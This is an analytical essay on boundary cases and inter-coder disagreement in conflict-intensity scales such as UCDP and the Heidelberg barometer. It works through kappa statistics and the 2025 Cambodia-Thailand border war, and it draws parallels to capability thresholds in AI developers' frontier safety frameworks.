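# Boundary cases and coder disagreement in conflict-intensity scales, and what they imply for AI capability levels

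## Graded scales, boundary cases and agreement between coders

A conflict-intensity scale is a set of ordered levels into which researchers sort wars and lesser political violence. Research groups have published such scales, and yearly counts based on them, for decades. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also graded those models by how dangerous their abilities are, and the grade determines which safeguards a company should have in place. Extreme cases are easy to classify. Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths* notes that conflict datasets readily distinguish deadly years from peaceful ones. Classification is harder near the boundaries between levels, where a small difference in the evidence, or a different person reading it, can change the label.

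Careful researchers reached very different counts of conflicts for 2025. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), in Sweden, counts an armed conflict from 25 battle-related deaths a year (fighters or civilians killed as a direct result of combat between the warring parties) and a war from 1,000. The program's yearly announcement, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), lists 65 conflicts with a state on at least one side, 13 of them wars. The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research (HIIK), in Germany, rates conflicts from 1 (dispute) to 5 (war), and many of those it rates are non-violent. HIIK's *359 Conflicts Globally* includes 28 wars and 138 non-violent conflicts in its total. The School for a Culture of Peace, in Barcelona, counted 40 armed conflicts in *Alert 2026!* (2026). Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED) records single events with no minimum number of deaths,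 and ranks countries by level of conflict.

### Levels and the lines between them

HIIK's *Methodology of the Heidelberg Conflict Research* defines five levels of conflict: dispute (1), non-violent crisis (2), violent crisis (3), limited war (4) and war (5). The scale is ordinal, meaning that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. The steps from violent crisis to limited war and from limited war to war need not be equal, and level 4 is not twice level 2. Averages of the levels are therefore misleading. A country with one war and one dispute averages 3, and so does a country with two violent crises, though hardly anyone would call the two situations alike.

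Deaths, unlike levels, have a fixed unit, and converting them into levels loses information. UCDP recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025. That war gets the same label as any conflict that reaches 1,000 deaths, while a conflict with 999 falls in the class below.

A threshold is the stated line between two levels, and it can be a number or a description. UCDP's thresholds are numbers. HIIK defines its violent levels in words (force used "sporadically" at level 3, "massively" at level 5) and adds numerical cut-offs, which it describes as "rather guidelines". A number is often more precise than a description, but coders still have to decide which deaths to count and which reports of them to believe.

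A boundary case is one whose evidence fits two adjacent levels, or whose level would change if the evidence changed slightly. If reports on a conflict support anything from 20 to 30 deaths in a year, and the threshold for an armed conflict is 25, the conflict could fall on either side. A conflict with exactly 25 well-documented deaths is also a boundary case, because a correction that removed one death would put it below the threshold.

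AI developers define levels of dangerous capability in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie each level to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Microsoft grades each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has two levels: High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open new ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places "Tracked" levels below "Critical" ones. All of these scales are ordinal. Critical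 is worse than high, but there is no unit of danger for measuring how much worse, or whether the step from medium to high is as large.

Boundary cases soon arose in AI capability levels. Anthropic (2026) reported that its preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated": some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

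### Coders and their codebooks

In conflict research, a coder reads sources and assigns each case its values, including its level, under written rules called a codebook. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose work truth commissions and criminal tribunals have used, defines coding in *Data coding and inter-rater reliability (IRR)* as converting unstructured information, such as a witness's testimony, into discrete facts about who did what to whom, where and when.

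UCDP starts each year with about 50,000 news reports. Many repeat one another or describe incidents outside the program's definitions, and the coders end up with 10,000 to 12,000 events. The coder then runs a checklist, a project manager tests the entries again, and scripts look for inconsistencies in locations, identifiers and death counts. These checks are good at catching errors such as a village placed on the wrong side of a border, but are less suited to catching judgement calls that another competent person would have made differently. To find those, a project has to give the same document to several coders, have them work separately, and compare the results. Inter-coder agreement is how often the coders assign the same value.

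At AI developers, the coder's role is split among staff who run tests, outside experts who comment, and a governance body that decides. The process still requires judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### Four sources of disagreement

Two people can apply the same rule to the same conflict and differ because they have read different sources. UCDP's director, Öberg (2025), writes in *Measurement Sophistry* that media close to the fighting report smaller incidents in more detail but are also more likely to favour one side. A coder who adds the local press will probably find more deaths, but will have to trust more partisan accounts to count them. Two teams assessing an AI model can differ for the same reason if one has only quick knowledge tests and the other has watched novices use the model in a laboratory.

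Coders who have read the same article can still interpret a rule differently. Where no reliable figures exist, HIIK's coders work from keywords in news reports. For the number of fighters involved, the phrase "large number" appears under both medium and high, so one coder can pick medium and another high without either breaking a rule. Frontier safety frameworks rely heavily on similar wording. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons, and whether a model meets it depends a good deal on how evaluators interpret "significantly".

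Datasets also differ because they follow different rules. The Correlates of War project, an older American dataset, and UCDP both set the threshold for war at 1,000 deaths in a year, but they count different deaths. According to Our World in Data, Correlates of War counts only combatants but includes those who died of disease and starvation, while UCDP also counts civilians but includes only deaths from the fighting itself. Rules about where one conflict ends and another begins matter just as much, since five of HIIK's 28 wars involve Myanmar. Anthropic expects similar differences among AI developers. In its policy, it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of using fixed safety levels, and it concedes that actors may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment.

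Finally, coders may combine the same evidence in different ways. A province with one month at level 5 and eleven months at level 3 is a 5 for the year if rated by its worst month and a 3 if rated by its typical month. (HIIK starts from the worst month and then adjusts for the year's totals.) Conflicting death tolls raise the same problem. Project Mars, a dataset of conventional wars since 1800, includes a war if the highest plausible estimate reaches 500 deaths. UCDP applies its own threshold to a best estimate, and uses the lower figure when no source is more reliable than the others. If one good source reports 400 deaths and an equally good one reports 600, the war meets a threshold of 500 by the Project Mars method but not by UCDP's. Strictly speaking, this is also a difference in rules, but it is easier to overlook because the definition of a level is usually easy to see, while the arithmetic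 is in the codebook.

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. If coders relied on different sources, wider reading can resolve it. If they interpreted the same evidence differently, training or a tighter definition can reduce it. Neither remedy will reconcile UCDP's count of 13 wars with HIIK's count of 28, because the two institutes could accept every fact in each other's files and still publish different totals.

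### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measure, and validity is its accuracy, meaning whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Öberg insists that both depend on what a dataset sets out to measure. Krippendorff explains in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that low reliability damages validity, since unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely. High reliability does not ensure validity, because two coders who make the same mistake every time agree perfectly.

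Conflict researchers argue about validity more than about anything else. Trinn and Wencker, in *Introducing the Heidelberg approach to conflict research*, object to measuring intensity by deaths alone, because deaths are only part of a conflict's consequences and don't measure its means, such as the weapons and the number of fighters. On their view, two coders could count every death correctly and still misjudge a campaign that killed few people but drove 100,000 from their homes. Öberg, by contrast, argues that a dataset that mixes in other kinds of violence is a less valid measure for someone studying the causes of civil war, because the extra events are noise for that purpose. All three are defending their own side's approach, but their positions are compatible once each says what the data are for.

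Making a measure more consistent can also make it less valid. UCDP excludes deaths from disease and starvation because they are difficult to identify, while Correlates of War includes them because they are integral to war. Excluding them makes it easier for two coders to reach the same figure, but that figure may be too narrow for some questions.

Reliability is much easier to check than validity, because it only takes a second coder. Checking validity takes a record of what really happened, and Öberg points out that researchers rarely have anything close to one. For AI models, that record would be of harm that nobody wants to see. For example, Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes alone do not make a strong case that it is high. Even if two laboratories scored those tests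 identically, their agreement would not help show how high the risk is.

### Cohen's kappa and what it can hide

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two coders give the same value. It flatters them when one level dominates. If two coders each gave level 3 to 90% of cases and level 4 to the rest, entirely at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa:

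κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each level. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Take an invented set of 100 violent conflicts that two coders have rated 3, 4 or 5.

| | Coder B: 3 | Coder B: 4 | Coder B: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: 3** | 60 | 6 | 0 | 66 |
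| **Coder A: 4** | 6 | 12 | 4 | 22 |
| **Coder A: 5** | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 66 | 22 | 12 | 100 |

The coders agree on 60 + 12 + 8 = 80 cases, so pₒ is 0.80. Chance agreement is the product of the two coders' shares at each level, summed over the levels, which gives 0.66² + 0.22² + 0.12², or about 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.60.

Plain kappa ignores the order of the levels in an ordinal scale, so it treats a split between 3 and 5 as no worse than a split between 3 and 4. Cohen introduced a weighted version for ordinal data in 1968 (Banerjee et al., 1999, *Beyond kappa*). With linear weights on three levels, a pair of ratings one level apart gets half credit and a pair two levels apart gets none. Observed agreement rises to 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90, expected agreement rises to 0.67, and weighted kappa is 0.23 / 0.33, or about 0.70. Quadratic weights,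 which are also common, give three-quarters credit for a one-level difference and raise weighted kappa to about 0.80 for the same ratings.

In the middle of the table, at least one coder rated 32 conflicts as level 4, and the coders agree on only 12 of those, or 38%. For level 3 they agree on 60 out of 72, or 83%. The easy cases keep the average agreement up. At level 5, the published totals would hide the disagreement, because each coder reports 12 wars but they agree on only eight of the 16 conflicts that either of them calls a war.

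So overall agreement can be high even when coders agree poorly at an important threshold. Weighting can make this harder to see, because it gives partial credit when coders choose neighbouring levels. That is reasonable for studying broad trends in violence, where a one-level error does little harm. It is a poor fit where a particular threshold triggers a safeguard, because a one-level error there is enough to get the decision wrong. Kappa also does not distinguish a false alarm (placing a case above a threshold it has not crossed) from a miss (placing it below one it has crossed), and the two seldom do equal harm. One partial remedy is to report agreement separately for each part of the coding. HRDAG calculates it field by field, as its *IRR* describes, and a project with a graded scale could do the same for each threshold.

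Researchers often translate kappa into words using bands that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. Values below 0 are poor, up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. The bands are conventions, and stricter researchers ask for 0.80 or 0.90. The unweighted kappa in the example is 0.601 to three places, which is between the moderate and substantial bands and so is itself a boundary case. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Removing 40 of the 60 conflicts that both coders rated 3, and changing nothing else, lowers it from 0.60 to 0.48, although neither coder has become worse at telling a limited war from a war.

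## Cambodia and Thailand in 2025: how the Heidelberg scale reaches its top level

Cambodia and Thailand have disputed their border since the 1950s, largely because they use different maps and the border is poorly marked, according to UCDP's *Government of Cambodia (Kampuchea)*. After clashes in 2011, the dispute caused no recorded deaths for more than a decade. On 28 May 2025, Thai soldiers killed a Cambodian soldier in an exchange of fire at a border pass. Several days of heavy fighting followed in late July, and almost three more weeks in December. HIIK raised its rating of the conflict from a dispute (level 1) in 2024 to a war (level 5) in 2025, the biggest jump its scale allows.

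HIIK's *Conflict Barometer 2025* (2026) counts at least 204 deaths in the conflict between Cambodia and Thailand in 2025: 123 Cambodian soldiers, 33 Cambodian civilians, 33 Thai soldiers and 15 Thai civilians. About 720,000 Cambodians and 540,000 Thais had to leave their homes. The deaths alone do not explain the top rating. Fighting between Baloch separatists and the government in Pakistan killed at least 623 people that year, three times as many, but HIIK rated that conflict one level lower, as a limited war (4).

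HIIK has used that method since 2011. Before then, its coders rated whole countries for whole years, based mainly on what the parties did, and only occasionally used figures for deaths and refugees. The revision narrowed the basic unit to the region-month (one province or equivalent in one calendar month) and gave coders five indicators to score. *Der Heidelberger Ansatz der Konfliktdatenerfassung* (Schwank, Trinn and Wencker 2013) explains that the designers chose the cut-offs so that the new levels would match the older, more interpretive ratings and "war" would keep roughly the same meaning. The cut-offs therefore reflect some twenty years of coders' judgement. The paper also concedes that clear numerical thresholds are almost always somewhat arbitrary.

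### Five indicators

For each region-month with violence, coders give each indicator 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Indicator | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | Light weapons | Heavy weapons, limited use | Heavy weapons, extensive use |
| **Personnel** | Up to 50 | 51 to 400 | More than 400 |
| **Deaths** | Up to 20 | 21 to 60 | More than 60 |
| **Refugees and displaced people** | Up to 1,000 | 1,001 to 20,000 | More than 20,000 |
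| **Destruction** | Massive in none of four areas | Massive in one or two | Massive in three or four |

HIIK classes rifles, machine guns and hand grenades as light weapons, and artillery, tanks, fighter jets and large bombs as heavy ones. For weapons and personnel, coders use the most severe single action of the month, so a hundred small patrols do not count as a large force. Personnel can also include people who are not fighting. If police fire on a peaceful crowd, HIIK counts the demonstrators too, because they are subjected to the violence.

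The other three indicators cover the whole month. Deaths count only if they result directly from violence, not from hunger or disease. Refugees count only in the month they fled. The four areas of destruction are infrastructure, housing, the economy and what HIIK calls identity-establishing goods, such as temples and libraries. Destruction in an area is massive if the damaged object was crucial to how that area functioned.

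HIIK's written method describes the low range as 0 to 20 deaths and the medium range as 20 to 60, so 20 deaths falls in both. In the Barometer's chart, 20 deaths score 0 and 21 score 1, which resolves the overlap.

### From five scores to one level

HIIK combines the scores two at a time. It combines the scores for weapons and personnel into a score for the means of violence, and those for refugees and destruction into a score for the threat to people's livelihood. It then combines the livelihood score with the score for deaths to get a score for consequences, and combines means with consequences to get the level.

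HIIK prints a separate table for each of these steps, but all four follow the same pattern. Add the two scores, and a total of 0 or 1 gives the lowest result, 2 gives the middle one, and 3 or 4 gives the highest. If *f* stands for that step and its three results are 0, 1 and 2, the whole procedure fits on one line:

level = 3 + *f*( *f*(weapons, personnel), *f*(deaths, *f*(refugees, destruction)) )

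Suppose a province has 20 deaths in a month, which scores 0, while the means of violence score 2 and the threat to livelihood scores 1. Deaths and threat add up to 1, so consequences score 0. Means and consequences add up to 2, the middle result, so the month counts as a limited war (4).

A 21st death raises the province's score for deaths to 1. Deaths and threat then add up to 2, so consequences score 1. Means and consequences add up to 3, which makes the month a war (5), the top level of the scale.

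The number of deaths needed for a region-month to reach level 5 (war) depends on the other indicators. The table gives the minimum.

| | Threat to livelihood: 0 | Threat to livelihood: 1 | Threat to livelihood: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Means of violence: 0** | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| **Means of violence: 1** | Impossible | 61 | 21 |
| **Means of violence: 2** | 61 | 21 | 0 |

If an army shells a province heavily enough to drive out more than 20,000 people and wreck its main roads, the month can count as a war even if nobody dies. But gunmen with rifles who attack in groups of up to 400 score 0 for means, however many people they kill, and the month cannot rate above a limited war, though the year's totals can still raise the conflict to a war. Both of these surprising results follow from the decision to measure how people fight as well as what the fighting does to them.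 Anyone who thinks of intensity mainly as loss of life will find the second hard to accept.

The order of the steps also gives the indicators unequal weight. Coders merge refugees and destruction into one score before combining it with deaths, so each of them generally matters less than deaths do. Rounding at every step also discards information. For example, a means score of 2 can stand for 60 soldiers with artillery or for 10,000.

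### The yearly rule

A conflict's yearly level starts from its worst region-month, which can hide a good deal of variation. Schwank and colleagues trace the conflict between Sri Lanka's government and the Tamil Tigers month by month. In 2000 it had six months of war, four of limited war and two of violent crisis, and the starting level for such a year is 5.

Coders then check the totals for the whole year and the whole conflict area, and raise or lower the level if those totals cross certain thresholds.

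| Change | Deaths in the year | | Refugees and displaced people in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raise 3 to 4** | More than 360 | or | More than 18,000 |
| **Raise 4 to 5** | More than 1,080 | or | More than 360,000 |
| **Lower 4 to 3** | Fewer than 120 | and | Fewer than 6,000 |
| **Lower 5 to 4** | Fewer than 360 | and | Fewer than 120,000 |

HIIK gets these figures by multiplying the monthly cut-offs by 18 (1.5 × 12 months) for raising a level and by 6 (0.5 × 12 months) for lowering one. In the published rule, both 360 and 1,080 are given as "18 times 60", but 360 is 18 times 20. The totals fit the rest of the rule, so the mistake is probably only in the explanation. Still, a coder who relied on the multiplication would wait for 1,080 deaths before raising a violent crisis to a limited war.

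The rule favours higher levels, because one high total is enough to raise a level but lowering it takes two low totals. The thresholds are also the same however many provinces are involved, so a conflict spread over ten provinces reaches them sooner than an equally intense one in a single province.

Two other wars of 2025 came close to these thresholds. HIIK counted at least 365 deaths in the fighting with militias in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If the count had been six lower, only displacement could have kept that conflict at level 5. In Pakistan's conflict with Islamist militants, HIIK counted at least 1,067 deaths and more than 10,000 displaced people. Neither figure is high enough to raise a limited war to a war, so if the coders followed the published rule, at least one province must have reached level 5 in a single month.

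### How the border war reached level 5

The Barometer's entry on Cambodia and Thailand gives the final level but not the scores for each province and month. Its figures for the two rounds of fighting narrow down what those scores could have been.

In July, Cambodian forces killed ten Thai soldiers and 14 Thai civilians, and Thai forces killed at least five Cambodian soldiers and 14 Cambodian civilians. Deaths probably scored 0 in each of the six Thai and two Cambodian provinces affected, although the total of 43 would score 1 if the whole border were a single region. The 19 Cambodian deaths could not have taken either Cambodian province past 20 by themselves, and a Thai province would have needed almost all of the 24 Thai deaths to pass 20. Schwank and colleagues acknowledge that provinces differ in size, but prefer them to a grid of equal squares because news reports usually place events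 by province, and most social and economic statistics use the same units.

With deaths at 0, the July level would have depended on the other indicators, and in Preah Vihear province it may have depended on how a coder judged the damage to one temple. Both armies used heavy weapons, including rocket launchers and aircraft, so means would have scored 2 as long as any one action involved more than 50 people. About 90,000 Cambodians fled from the two provinces, very likely more than 20,000 from each, for a refugee score of 2. Thai strikes also damaged large parts of the Preah Vihear temple, a World Heritage site. If there was no massive destruction elsewhere in the province, judging the temple damage massive would raise destruction from 0 to 1, the threat to livelihood from 1 to 2, consequences from 0 to 1, and the month from a limited war to a war.

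The December fighting was easier to classify. HIIK's figures for that round total 159 deaths, including at least 110 Cambodian soldiers and 25 Cambodian civilians. If those 135 people died in the six Cambodian provinces that HIIK names, at least one province had 23 or more deaths, enough to score 1 for deaths. Some 630,000 Cambodians fled, an average of more than 100,000 per province. With heavy weapons in constant use, a province with at least 21 deaths and more than 20,000 people in flight would count as being at war under HIIK's tables, however the coder rated the destruction.

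The year's total of 204 deaths was well under 360, which met one of the two conditions for lowering the conflict to a limited war. Displacement did not meet the other condition, because the year's total of 1.26 million was more than ten times the 120,000 threshold, so the conflict stayed at 5.

The displacement total probably counts anyone who fled in both July and December twice, because it is exactly the sum of the figures for those months. Schwank and colleagues say that people who flee and return repeatedly should count only once. The double counting doesn't change the rating, because the December figure alone is 1.03 million, far above the 360,000 needed to raise a limited war to a war. So even if every coder had rated the worst province at 4, the border conflict would have ended the year at 5.

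So the yearly label is secure under HIIK's rule, even though some of the monthly ratings behind it could easily have been different. It depends on one indicator, displacement, without which the same fighting would have been rated a limited war. HIIK describes the July displacement as temporary, but its rule doesn't consider how long people stay away, so a family that returns after a week counts as much as one that never returns.

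The entry is also inconsistent about Cambodian soldiers and civilians. Its figures for the separate clashes add up to 117 soldiers and 39 civilians, but its annual totals are 123 and 33. Both pairs add up to 156, and HIIK's scale treats soldiers and civilians alike, so the level is unaffected. In a dataset that counts only combatants, the count would differ by six depending on which figures were used.

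### What coders have to judge

HIIK recognises three grades of evidence, which it calls "traffic lights of reliability". The best is a reliable figure, followed by keywords in news reports. If neither is available, coders may rely on their own knowledge and experience of the conflict. The published intensity level does not show which grade was used.

The keywords overlap for deaths as well as for personnel, with "high numbers" listed under both medium and high. If a province scores 2 for the means of violence and 0 for the threat to livelihood, and the only report is of high numbers of dead, a coder who reads that as medium will record a limited war, and one who reads it as high will record a war.

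Some indicators need judgement even when reporting is good. Schwank and colleagues say that coders must assess subjectively how heavily the parties used their weapons and how serious the destruction was, and that even the numerical indicators require coders to decide which figures to trust. The Barometer's entry on the border war gives precise counts of the dead and injured but not the number of troops in any one action. Two national armies were exchanging artillery fire, so it is safe to assume more than 50. More than 400 is also plausible, but a coder would have to estimate the number.

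The cut-offs may also be less strict than the tables suggest. HIIK calls them guidelines, so a coder with 20 confirmed deaths and good reason to expect more might feel free to score the month as if there were 21. That could be the more accurate choice, but two careful coders could then give the same confirmed count different scores, and a reader of the final dataset would have no way to tell.

The Heidelberg researchers use only public material: news agencies, large newspapers and broadcasters, the local press and academic studies. They have to allow for bias in these sources, because some local media are partisan and international media tend to concentrate on the most violent conflicts. Schwank and colleagues describe two safeguards, a list of preferred outlets and a database that stores the source of each piece of information. They doubt that staff on the ground would do better, since people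 in a conflict zone usually cannot see the fighting directly either and may be less independent.

### Checks on the coding

HIIK named 201 researchers for 2025. Many projects could not afford a staff of that size, but HIIK's researchers are volunteers. Stueber and Geugjes (2019), in *Subnational Intensities of Violent Political Conflicts in 2017*, describe several rounds of internal revision followed by review by outside experts, which they say contributes to the data's "high reliability". According to Schwank and colleagues, regional working groups discuss how each conflict developed, and then experienced staff, trained academic leaders and external specialists on the region review the information.

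HIIK does not appear to publish figures on coder agreement. Neither its methodology nor the article by Stueber and Geugjes gives a kappa or percentage. Group discussion and review may well improve the final ratings, but they do not replace having coders work separately. The claim of high reliability may be true, but the review process alone does not establish it.

In *A multidimensional and disaggregated dataset on political conflicts in Asia and Oceania*, Wencker and Trinn describe more than 6,300 violent region-months from 2000 to 2014, based on 31,500 indicator scores, but they don't report how often coders agreed. Measuring this would not be hard. A second group of coders could rescore one region-month in twenty without seeing the original scores, which would give about 315 pairs of ratings to compare and a separate agreement rate for each indicator. Agreement would probably be lowest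 for weapons and destruction, since those scores depend most on judgement.

Outsiders would struggle to run such a test on the recent global data. HIIK's downloadable yearly files are organised by conflict. The University of Lille's *Conflict Barometer (v. 2021)*, an independent description of one of those files, lists variables for the type of conflict, its intensity and what the parties want, but none for deaths. It also lists a "corrected intensity" for earlier years that HIIK has re-evaluated. Comparing the original and corrected levels would show how often HIIK revised its ratings, but a second coder might still dispute ratings that nobody revisited.

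Sundberg and colleagues, who built Uppsala's dataset on fighting between non-state groups, also raised a scholarly objection in 2012. Schwank and colleagues cite it when they say that the 2011 revision makes the data more precise, easier to trace and more reliable, in effect replying with the revision. Their broader defence is the Heidelberg objection to measuring intensity by deaths alone, which HIIK's Jasper Linke also raised in Heidelberg University's *New database for political conflicts* (2016).

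Wencker and Trinn offer some evidence that the levels reflect real differences. In their analysis of Asian regions, larger populations were associated with more violent crises but had no clear link to limited wars or wars. A large share of young people showed the opposite pattern. Such differences would be less likely if the levels were mostly noise. But a link can also be statistically significant at one level and not at another because the higher levels have fewer cases, so the finding is suggestive at best.

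Comparing HIIK's results with those of other institutes is no substitute for coding the same material twice. In 2001 Wolf-Dieter Eberwein and Sven Chojnacki compared four conflict databases, including HIIK's predecessor, KOSIMO. They found, unexpectedly, that databases with different approaches overlapped more than databases with similar ones. Schwank and colleagues suggest this was because newer projects had started from the lists of older ones. Where that happened, two datasets may agree on a war because one project copied it from the other.

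### Other labels for the same fighting

UCDP's *General information* puts the 2025 deaths at 252, with a low estimate of 249 and a high estimate of 442. That makes the fighting an armed conflict, and even the high estimate is less than half the number UCDP requires for a war. UCDP gives the 2011 fighting the same label, although it recorded 29 deaths that year, just above the minimum for an armed conflict.

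UCDP's estimate is 48 deaths higher than HIIK's count, which HIIK describes as a confirmed minimum. Swapping the two figures would change neither label, because both are below HIIK's threshold of 360 deaths and UCDP's threshold of 1,000. With UCDP's high estimate of 442 deaths, HIIK would still have rated the conflict at level 5, but the rating would no longer have depended on the displacement.

Other institutes mostly chose words closer to UCDP's. Escola de Cultura de Pau newly classed the dispute as an armed conflict and called it one of the most intense interstate conflicts in Southeast Asia in recent decades. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), working from Uppsala's data, wrote of "clashes between Thailand and Cambodia". During the July fighting, ACLED's *Cambodia-Thailand* reported more than 30 violent incidents and at least 35 deaths. By January 2026, ACLED's *Cambodia* page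 described "a large-scale border conflict".

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) grades armed conflicts by their estimated deaths in the year. A major armed conflict has more than 10,000, and a high-intensity one has 1,000 to 9,999. For 2025, SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* counts five major and 20 high-intensity conflicts, and lists Cambodia and Thailand among six armed conflicts between states. HIIK placed the fighting between Cambodia and Thailand at the top of its scale, but even UCDP's highest estimate of deaths would put it below both of SIPRI's bands.

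## The 25-death threshold in the Uppsala data and its coders' own doubts

UCDP labels the fighting between Cambodia and Thailand solely by the number of people killed. It does not consider displacement, which kept that conflict at HIIK's top level. The Uppsala scale has only two levels, armed conflict and war, and needs no tables for combining scores. The difficulties come earlier, when coders decide which deaths belong to a conflict and how many a news report supports.

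### The parts of the definition

The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines an armed conflict as the use of armed force between two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, over a stated disagreement about government or territory, with at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. Any one of these criteria can determine whether a case counts as an armed conflict.

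The government is whichever party controls the capital, even if it controls very little else. Its opponent can be another state or an organisation that has announced a name for itself and fights for a political aim. Spontaneous violence does not qualify, however many people it kills. A foreign state that sends troops to help one side becomes a secondary party and does not have to meet the 25-death threshold itself.

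UCDP calls the disagreement an incompatibility. It can concern the political system, the make-up of the central government, or the status of a territory, as when a group demands autonomy or secession. Coders identify it from what the parties say they are fighting over, and Pettersson warns that this does not explain why they are fighting. A state can have only one internal conflict over government in a given year, but it can have several over different territories.

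Armed force covers any material means, including sticks, stones, fire and water. Civilians caught in crossfire or bombardment count towards the 25 deaths, but UCDP records deliberate attacks on civilians separately, as one-sided violence. It records fighting between two non-government groups as non-state conflict. UCDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* classifies the attacks on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 as one-sided violence, because the towers were neither a military target nor a representation of the government. It classifies the attack on the Pentagon, a military installation, as state-based violence. So deaths from one organisation's attacks on one morning go into two totals, and only the state-based total counts towards the 25-death threshold for an armed conflict.

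### Twenty-five deaths and a thousand

UCDP shares its 1,000-death threshold for war with the older Correlates of War project. Its lower threshold of 25 deaths adds what it calls minor armed conflicts. Of the 65 conflicts UCDP counted for 2025, 52 stayed below 1,000 deaths, so a dataset with only the upper threshold would have left them out.

That explains the value of a low threshold, but Pettersson's definition gives no reason for choosing 25 over 20 or 50. Our World in Data notes that some datasets start at 500 or 1,000 deaths, others at a few dozen, and that two on militarised disputes between states include cases in which nobody died. A researcher could defend any of these starting points, depending on the subject of the study.

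A low threshold is also more sensitive to small errors. Five missing deaths are 0.5 per cent of a 1,000-death threshold but 20 per cent of a 25-death one. A single attack can be enough to reach 25 deaths, as the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland was in 1998.

UCDP's dataset once had a third category, "intermediate", between minor conflict and war. It covered conflicts with more than 25 but fewer than 1,000 deaths in the current year and more than 1,000 over their whole history. Many users treated the three categories as an ordinal scale, although an intermediate conflict could easily have had fewer deaths that year than a minor one. UCDP went back to two levels and used a separate yes-or-no variable to record whether a conflict had passed 1,000 deaths in total.

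### Pairs of enemies and calendar years

The 25 deaths have to occur within one dyad, UCDP's term for a pair of opposing parties. Pettersson gives the example of two rebel groups that each fight the government over the same issue, with 20 deaths in each dyad. Although 40 people died, UCDP records no armed conflict because neither dyad reached 25. It would record one if a single group fought the government and 25 people died.

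The rule makes the label depend on how rebels organise. Suppose fighting between a government and a rebel group kills 40 people a year. If the group splits into two equal factions and UCDP treats them as separate parties, the conflict can disappear from the count without any drop in the violence. This is partly reasonable, because the definition is meant to capture organised campaigns and not a country's general level of violence. But anyone who uses the list to identify violent countries will be misled.

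Counting deaths by calendar year has a similar effect. Thirty deaths between June and September qualify as an armed conflict, but 30 between November and February may not, because the new year can divide them into two totals below 25. In the conflict over Eritrea, then part of Ethiopia, the first battle-related deaths came in September 1961, but UCDP did not record 25 in a single year until 1964.

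### Turning reports into numbers

UCDP gives low, best and high estimates of the deaths in each event. Only the best estimate counts towards the thresholds, and it comes from the source that the coder considers most reliable. The high estimate can include a larger claim that is still plausible, or deaths that coders cannot firmly attribute to one pair of parties or one type of violence.

The three figures are not a confidence interval, which is a range that should contain the true number with some stated probability. In about three-quarters of events, coders had one figure from a trusted source and entered it as the low, best and high estimates, according to Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*. The range for these events has no width only because coders had no second figure. In about 1% of events, the high estimate is lower than the best one. This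 can happen when a source gives a total for several clashes and coders subtract the deaths they have already recorded individually.

For about 7% of events, coders enter zero as the best estimate and record the reported deaths only in the high estimate, so those deaths don't count toward the 25-death threshold. Coders often do this because the only source is biased or the link to the conflict is slightly uncertain.

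Many reports give no death count. For these, coders have since 2010 used what UCDP calls a "vague number translator". The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) prints the translator in an appendix, and some of its entries are below.

| Wording in the source | Deaths entered |
|---|---|
| "a few", "some" or "numerous" | 2 |
| "many" | 3 |
| "over a dozen" | 13 |
| "dozens" | 24 |
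| "scores" | 40 |
| "hundreds" | 200 |
| "thousands" | 2,000 |

The translator's entry for "dozens" is 24 deaths, one short of the threshold. If the only fighting in a dyad that year is a clash that reportedly killed dozens of people, it is not coded as an armed conflict. One more death anywhere in the same dyad that year makes it one. Coders can depart from the table where the context or the quality of the source justifies it, but the public dataset does not show when a number came from a vague phrase, so a reader cannot tell whether 24 deaths were counted or converted from "dozens".

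Even so, the table removes a kind of disagreement that HIIK's overlapping keywords make likely. Two Uppsala coders who read that "many" people died will normally both enter 3, though 3 may be a poor estimate of the actual toll.

### Cases close to the threshold

After a first pass through each month's news, UCDP's coders search more sources and languages for information on conflicts that are only a few deaths short of inclusion. Högbladh describes no matching search for conflicts that have only just qualified. The extra search should reduce the number of missed conflicts, but it also means that a conflict with 23 recorded deaths is checked again, while one with 26 may not be. If this has a large effect, the published data should show unusually few yearly totals just below 25 and unusually many just above it.

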